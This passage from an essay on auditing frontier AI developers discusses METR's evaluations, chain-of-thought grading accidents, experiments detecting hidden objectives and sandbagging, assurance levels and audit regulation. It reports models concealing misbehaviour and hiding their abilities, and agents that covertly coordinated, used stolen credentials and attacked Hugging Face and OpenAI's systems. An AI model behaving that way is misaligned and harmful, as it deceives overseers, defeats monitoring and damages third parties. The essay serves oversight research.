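METR also took some reassurance from the model's bad behaviour. It had seen the model cheat, and OpenAI had told it about incidents in which the model concealed misbehaviour. METR reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught these, it would probably catch something worse. This is only moderately convincing, because monitoring that catches clumsy concealment may still miss skilled concealment. METR recognised the problem and warned that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether a model was behaving better or just hiding its misbehaviour better, and tests before release don't normally provide that access.

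### A representation letter for GPT-5

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR needed to make but could not test. One was that GPT-5's training had not encouraged it to hide relevant information. OpenAI replied that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. Another assumption was that METR's results were consistent with what OpenAI's own researchers knew. OpenAI answered that it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the results, and of no internal tools that would drastically improve the model's performance.

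METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says these answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Readers of its evaluation could not judge the checklist's exact wording. Sato, a METR employee, explained that METR had redacted that wording and some other details, but that the redactions did not affect its conclusions.

The checklist closely resembles the representation letter that managers sign for an auditor, since both cover facts that only the party being examined knows. METR used a similar checklist for Anthropic and printed the questions in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). One question, on completeness, asks the company to confirm that it has withheld nothing else that researchers would consider essential.

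Auditors treat such letters as their weakest evidence. METR relied much more heavily on OpenAI's answers because it had little other evidence about how the company had trained GPT-5.

The legal consequences of a false answer also differ. American securities rules forbid a listed company's directors and officers from making materially false statements to its auditor. Those rules did not apply to OpenAI's answers to METR in 2025, because OpenAI was not a listed company and METR was not auditing its accounts. A deliberate lie might still have breached a contract or the general law on fraud. Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has forbidden frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models. It might cover a false answer to an evaluator, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

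METR tried to make Anthropic's answers more reliable by asking the company to let its employees read them, so that someone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. By the time it published its review, it had interviewed only one of them and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

### Honest answers that were wrong

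Anthropic first told METR that training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the chain of thought of the models under review. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its risk report. METR still could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer model than into its predecessor.

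Pressure on the chain of thought matters because evaluators read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. OpenAI had a policy against grading the chain of thought during training. It disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (CoT is chain of thought, and RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward) that it had accidentally done so for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, and had discovered this only later, with a new automated system. GPT-5 Thinking was not on the list, so the disclosure does not contradict OpenAI's answers about that model. But if METR had asked the same question about GPT-5.4 Thinking before the discovery, OpenAI could have given a sincere answer that was false.

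Anthropic made a similar mistake with about 8% of the training episodes for its Claude Mythos Preview model, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error also affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood, an AI safety research group, thinks checking 100 random samples would probably have caught it. The chance that 100 random episodes would include none of the affected ones is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding an earlier accident at Anthropic, which affected less than 0.01% of samples.

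In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. Redwood was an informed outsider, and its opinion was wrong even though it was reasonable given the available evidence.

OpenAI later asked Redwood Research to comment on a draft of its disclosure. OpenAI had found no clear sign that the accidental grading made its models' reasoning less informative, and Redwood mostly agreed. But even slight pressure on the reasoning could matter with enough training, and OpenAI kept the amount of training secret for commercial reasons. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes three ways to treat such gaps. A reviewer who assumes that the missing facts support the company would find OpenAI's case very reasonable. One who ignores claims made without evidence would find it a bit weaker. One who assumes that the company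 selected its evidence to persuade would not find it convincing at all.

An auditor looking for fraud has to think like the last of these reviewers. AI evaluators rarely can, because they could then conclude almost nothing.

### How often are AI auditors right?

Researchers can measure auditors' accuracy by planting a problem in a model and asking auditors to find it, much as the back-checkers in Gujarat compared auditors' readings with their own. Marks and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a hidden objective by training it on fake documents about invented biases in the systems that score AI answers. Teams with different levels of access then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

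Auditors found the planted behaviour, which was broad, common and easy to trigger. METR was not surprised, especially where the auditors could see the training data. METR doubted whether a developer would catch a rarer or more sophisticated problem, and this experiment provides little evidence about that.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* later reported that an AI investigator solved the same game 13% of the time under realistic conditions, partly because it stuck to its early guesses. The success rate rose to 42% when researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings.

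In February 2026, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger test, using 56 models that each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Asking the models directly did not reveal the behaviour. An automated investigator that could only chat with them identified it 35.5% of the time. With the best additional tool, which used a second model to generate varied prompts, the investigator succeeded 58.0% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate its accuracy, because it had ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

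Tools for looking inside the models helped less than the best prompting tools, and one of them cut the success rate to 22.3%. This suggests that deeper access alone may not solve the problem. Still, the investigator was a small AI model, and a skilled person might make better use of the same tools.

Some of the failures may also be due to the test itself. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from the collection and found that only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour. These were smaller versions than those used for the main AuditBench results, so the finding may not carry over. A new method that retrains a limited number of a model's parameters worked on all seven. An outside evaluator could use this method only if the developer let them retrain the model.

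Auditors did worst when someone was trying to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners five models, of which two hid their abilities in tests and three were harmless. After 160 hours, the team had classified one model correctly, missing one of the deceptive models and accusing all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two right, slightly fewer than the 2.5 that coin tosses would get on average.

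Five models and one team are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the opposing team had deliberately trained its models to be hard to classify. That is a fair test of what a dishonest developer could do, but problems that arise by accident may be easier to find. The false accusations matter as much as the miss, because a regulator could not block a model based on the findings of auditors who also flag harmless models.

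### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an AI evaluation need to know how much the evaluators could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. The second level requires grey-box access, which gives evaluators a limited view of a model's internal workings, while white-box access gives them a full view. The paper's cost figures are loose estimates, and its dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

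| Level | Access | Duration and cost | Can detect | Cannot detect | Feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions; some internal information | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Any deliberate concealment; abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out | Already |
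| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access; internal safety documents; interviews across the company | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence; cherry-picked results; policies that staff don't follow | Long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access; power to examine any system or decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
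| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

AAL-1 resembles limited assurance in accounting. A typical conclusion would be that evaluators found no evidence of a particular danger in three weeks of testing. Brundage and colleagues accept that some other professions would not call this work an audit. AAL-2 catches sloppiness much better but, like AAL-1, assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving its auditors. A developer that hid evidence as thoroughly as PIP did could pass both.

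The upper levels borrow from nuclear inspection. Auditors would track how a company uses its computer chips, so that a secret training run would show up as unexplained computing, much as stolen plutonium should show up as material unaccounted for. Brundage and colleagues hope that AAL-4 could one day verify an agreement between the United States and China, but considered it infeasible when they wrote.

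They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an evaluator can be right about one model and still mislead readers about the developer. The public version of a model may be well controlled while the company's staff use a riskier version with wider permissions. A small change, such as giving the model a new tool, can also make an earlier conclusion out of date.

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Evaluators have since moved only part of the way toward AAL-2. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was mostly at AAL-1, because it relied on access through OpenAI's interface and on OpenAI's written answers. METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to AAL-2, because Anthropic shared an unredacted version. But an evaluator who has read a company's full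 argument still hasn't reproduced its tests or checked that staff follow its rules.

Some of the remaining obstacles are technical. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure systems that could give auditors deeper access and those that companies use. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried special hardware that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

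Chiodo argues that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor who receives a million documents is no better off than one who receives none. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing outside evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees, which could make AAL-2 achievable. Two months later, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) still described independent evaluation as relying on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

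## Who hires AI auditors, and what would keep them independent?

A frontier developer usually chooses its own evaluators and decides what they may see and publish. Evaluators can test a released model like any other customer, but they need the developer's permission to see more. Of the 15 evaluation reports that METR lists, 12 were produced in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone could download.

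The terms were worse when METR did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, under confidentiality agreements. As *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains, METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected the findings to affect a release. METR asked people not to call this work an audit.

### Four developers and a silent exit

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. They also answered questions about the models' abilities, how each company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was making progress. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that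 they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against security and monitoring.

No company had the right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier contracts. But each could redact or anonymise non-public facts about itself, and METR noted that it had done so only if METR considered the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also withdraw without public notice.

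An industry can look safer than it is if developers can leave an evaluation without the public being told. Suppose that 20 of 100 developers have a serious problem, and half of those 20 leave when the evaluator finds it. The report then covers 90 developers, 10 of them with a serious problem, so the reported rate is 11% instead of 20% even though nobody has fixed anything. There is no sign that a company left METR's pilot, but readers would not know if one had.

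METR wrote that its dependence on good relationships with the companies had influenced the design of the pilot, including these terms, and smaller decisions such as which redactions to contest. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, but it did not report holding flattering claims to the same standard.

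METR stands by its conclusions, and it has no fees to protect. It is funded mainly by donations, which it refuses from employees of frontier developers. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses a lot of free access to their models. METR's statement suggests that an unpaid verifier can feel pressure to keep its access, much as a paid one may stay silent to keep a client's fees.

### Six days at OpenAI

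In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood researcher investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

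OpenAI first planned for two days on its premises, but it invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data, which brought the total to six days. It also shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The investigators had seven questions to answer about the agents' behaviour up to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the way OpenAI investigated the attack. OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen that account in advance and did not check its claims.

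METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, because three people could not read so many long transcripts themselves. It mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the incident. The AI agents that read the transcripts were often unreliable. One agent's summary, for example, did not make clear that another agent had acted deceptively when it used stolen credentials. The investigators also could not run experiments on the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

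OpenAI could redact anything not already public. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, whereas the private report had more than 100. METR stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. But METR also admitted that it worried developers might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this worry had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

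Critics objected that the scope was far too narrow, and that nobody should call an investigation independent if the company can refuse the next one. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent because OpenAI had let outsiders in while its own investigation was still open.

The critics preferred the model of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. The board chooses what to examine and can demand evidence by subpoena. It lets the manufacturer's engineers help establish the facts but keeps them out of its analysis. By that standard, it was normal for METR to get data and explanations from OpenAI's staff, but not for OpenAI to set the questions. METR's report is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it can't show whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack.

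### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. The team's six members can publish their conclusions without a company veto (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). But Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

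Redactions can remove much of an audit's evidence even when the company has no veto. Between August and October, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team saw performance data on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and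 could not discuss.

Investors don't see a financial auditor's working papers either, but they can put some trust in the opinion because a PCAOB inspector may later read them. Nobody inspects METR's files this way, so readers have to trust its interpretation of evidence that, by its own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not, because METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks accountants' independence rules would probably disqualify METR. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have to step aside.

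METR's record is the best evidence against the first charge. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. METR also reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator afraid to offend its host would probably have kept quiet about this.

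Gyges is right about authority, though. METR can publish its doubts about the threshold, but it can't make Anthropic act on them. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, and they have legal powers that METR lacks. Even with those powers, supervisors don't always force a bank to fix its problems in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks.

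### A $1 billion evaluation partner

Anthropic has also hired Accenture, a large consulting company, to attack its models in search of weaknesses and to test its safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report their findings.

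Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Neither kind of funding exists yet. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

This is awkward because Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include financial independence. Accenture can reply that it is far too big to depend on Anthropic. If it received the whole of Anthropic's $1 billion, that would be

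$1 billion / 5 = $200 million a year,

or about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Enron was also a small client for Arthur Andersen as a whole and a very large one for its Houston office. At Accenture, a specialist AI business called Faculty leads the evaluation work, so Faculty's dependence on Anthropic matters more than the whole group's.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, so how companies treat employees who talk to them matters. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said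 that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

Outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both could be partly true, because an employee might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something it needed to know. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions, as Boeing's designees hesitated to raise problems with the FAA.

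A clearer rule on what employees may tell AI evaluators would help both sides. British company law gives a financial auditor the right to demand information from any employee of the company, so an employee who answers is doing what the law requires. AI evaluators have no such right. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to people inside the company who can act on them, but it does not list outside evaluators among the people they may tell.

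### What the rules require

Illinois has gone furthest towards requiring audits of frontier developers. Its SB 315 requires an independent audit every year from 2028, with a published summary. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. Accountants use "financial interest" to mean things such as shares and loans, not the audit fee. If Illinois reads the phrase the same way, developers will still be able to choose and pay their auditors.

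California and New York rely more on disclosure. Under SB 53, a large developer must explain how it uses outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks and, when it releases a new frontier model, how far they were involved. A developer could probably comply by reporting that it had used none. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required annual audits. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers but does not require them to hire an auditor.

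The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. A public call that stays open for 20 working days counts as a search. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that offers unattractive terms might also escape the requirement.

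In the United States, six companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review whether they are complying. The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could keep its promise to hire an auditor just by signing a contract by 31 December.

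One dispute in Congress is whether evaluators should need a licence. In October, Politico published a draft bill, circulated by Anthropic, that would not require one. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Licensing would keep out evaluators without relevant skills, and the threat of losing a licence could deter dishonest ones. But licensing made little difference at Enron, where Andersen's partners were licensed accountants. A strict test could also reduce an already short list of evaluators to a few firms with close ties to developers.

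### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

New York City has required audits of some AI systems since July 2023. Under its Local Law 144, an employer that uses software to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor mainly compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio of the two rates is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio that software must meet.

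Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the results. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, less than 5%. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because the law covers only software that plays a large part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with a bad ratio also has a reason not to publish it, since rejected applicants could use the figure in a lawsuit.

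The city did little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

Illinois should avoid the first difficulty, because only a handful of well-known companies build frontier models. But it could easily repeat the second. If nobody reads the audits or asks for missing ones, developers will have little reason to pay for good audits.

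### Who should pay and who should choose?

Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms of engagement, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want the field to look for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients.

Developers could pay into a common fund, and the amounts would be small by their standards. A thorough audit might cost $5 million a year, which fits Brundage and colleagues' loose estimate for their third assurance level. At that price, $200 million a year would pay for 40 audits. Payments should be compulsory, because a company that can stop contributing still has power over the fund. The United States already funds the PCAOB through a compulsory fee on listed companies and some financial firms.

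A fund would not be enough if developers could still choose their auditors, because they could shop around for a lenient one, as car owners do with emissions tests. The Gujarat experiment combined central payment with random assignment and back-checks, so it can't show how well a fund would work alone.

Assigning auditors is harder when there are few of them. Suppose a public body has five firms on its list. Two sell services built on the developer's models, and a third has just hired several of the developer's former staff, so the body must choose between the other two. Choosing at random still stops the developer from picking the friendlier one. But both may employ people who trained in the same places as the developer's staff and share their view of what is dangerous, so assignment does less to address the friendships that worry Gyges.

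METR's experience suggests that access affects an auditor's independence at least as much as money does. METR took no fee from OpenAI or Anthropic but still adjusted its decisions to stay on good terms with them. A legal right to enter the company, see specified records and question staff would remove much of that pressure. IAEA inspectors have such a right under safeguards agreements, although Iran shows that a determined government can still shut them out. A developer is easier to compel than a state because a court can fine the developer or a regulator can block its product.

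Cooling-off periods help with a narrower problem. Evaluators may favour a developer they hope to work for, as the credit analysts who inflated their future employers' ratings did. A rule modelled on the one-year limit in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act could discourage evaluators from joining a developer soon after examining it. But banning all moves between developers and evaluators would be a mistake while so few people understand frontier models. Many of these people learned what they know at a developer, and some may become evaluators only if they can later go back.

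### Checking the evaluators

Fixed standards for AI audits are hard to write now because nobody has agreed on what a good audit contains, and because a standard could be out of date before an auditor applies it. METR published its view of Anthropic's mid-July models in early November, almost four months later. An annual audit could easily miss several generations of models.

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim et al., 2024) proposes a permanent board to keep audit methods up to date, and argues that having many inconsistent standards would do harm. Enron's 3% rule supports the case for updating methods, since Andersen kept checking it after it had become meaningless. But the board's independence would depend on who chooses its members. If developers supply most of its experts, it may write standards that developers already meet. If a government appoints it, a new administration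 can replace its members, as happened at the PCAOB.

The board would also need to check whether evaluators get the right answer. American medical laboratories are tested with samples whose contents the sender already knows. The board could similarly send evaluators models with planted problems, mixed with harmless ones to catch false accusations. The pass mark would have to be modest at first, because investigators in experiments so far have often missed planted behaviours or accused harmless models.

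Back-checks on real audits would give evaluators a reason to be careful with every test. Suppose each test in an audit has a 20% chance of being repeated by another team, and an evaluator has misreported five of them. The chance that the second team repeats at least one of the five is

1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67, or 67%.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the second team would have to run each test often enough to distinguish a false report from random variation. The team would also need the same version of the model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI cut off access to the main model involved, so nobody could repeat the agents' behaviour under controlled conditions. Requiring developers to preserve such models for inspectors would fix this at little cost.

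### Inspectors from the government

Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes in other industries to see which AI audits the state should do itself. They recommended that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals, because the information is sensitive and mistakes could do great harm. Under public supervision, private firms could examine a company's management and security, and test models without that access. Stein and colleagues estimated that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public staff.

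This division of work is sensible, but the FAA's shortage of staff to oversee Boeing shows how hard it could be to carry out. AI developers can pay staff far more than a government normally does, so an agency may end up relying on explanations from the developers' employees too.

Governments also have interests. A government that uses a developer's models in its armed forces may not want to hear that the models are unsafe, and one that dislikes a company's politics could use an inspection to punish it. Paying inspectors from public funds would not help with either problem. Private evaluators could provide some protection if they kept the right to examine the same models and publish a different conclusion.

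Teams of inspectors from several countries, like those that assess Europe's medical-device certifiers, would be harder for any one government to control. Secrecy is the obstacle to using such teams for AI. Anthropic was unwilling to let METR publish details that might help its competitors, and the American government would probably be at least as reluctant to show such details to foreign inspectors.
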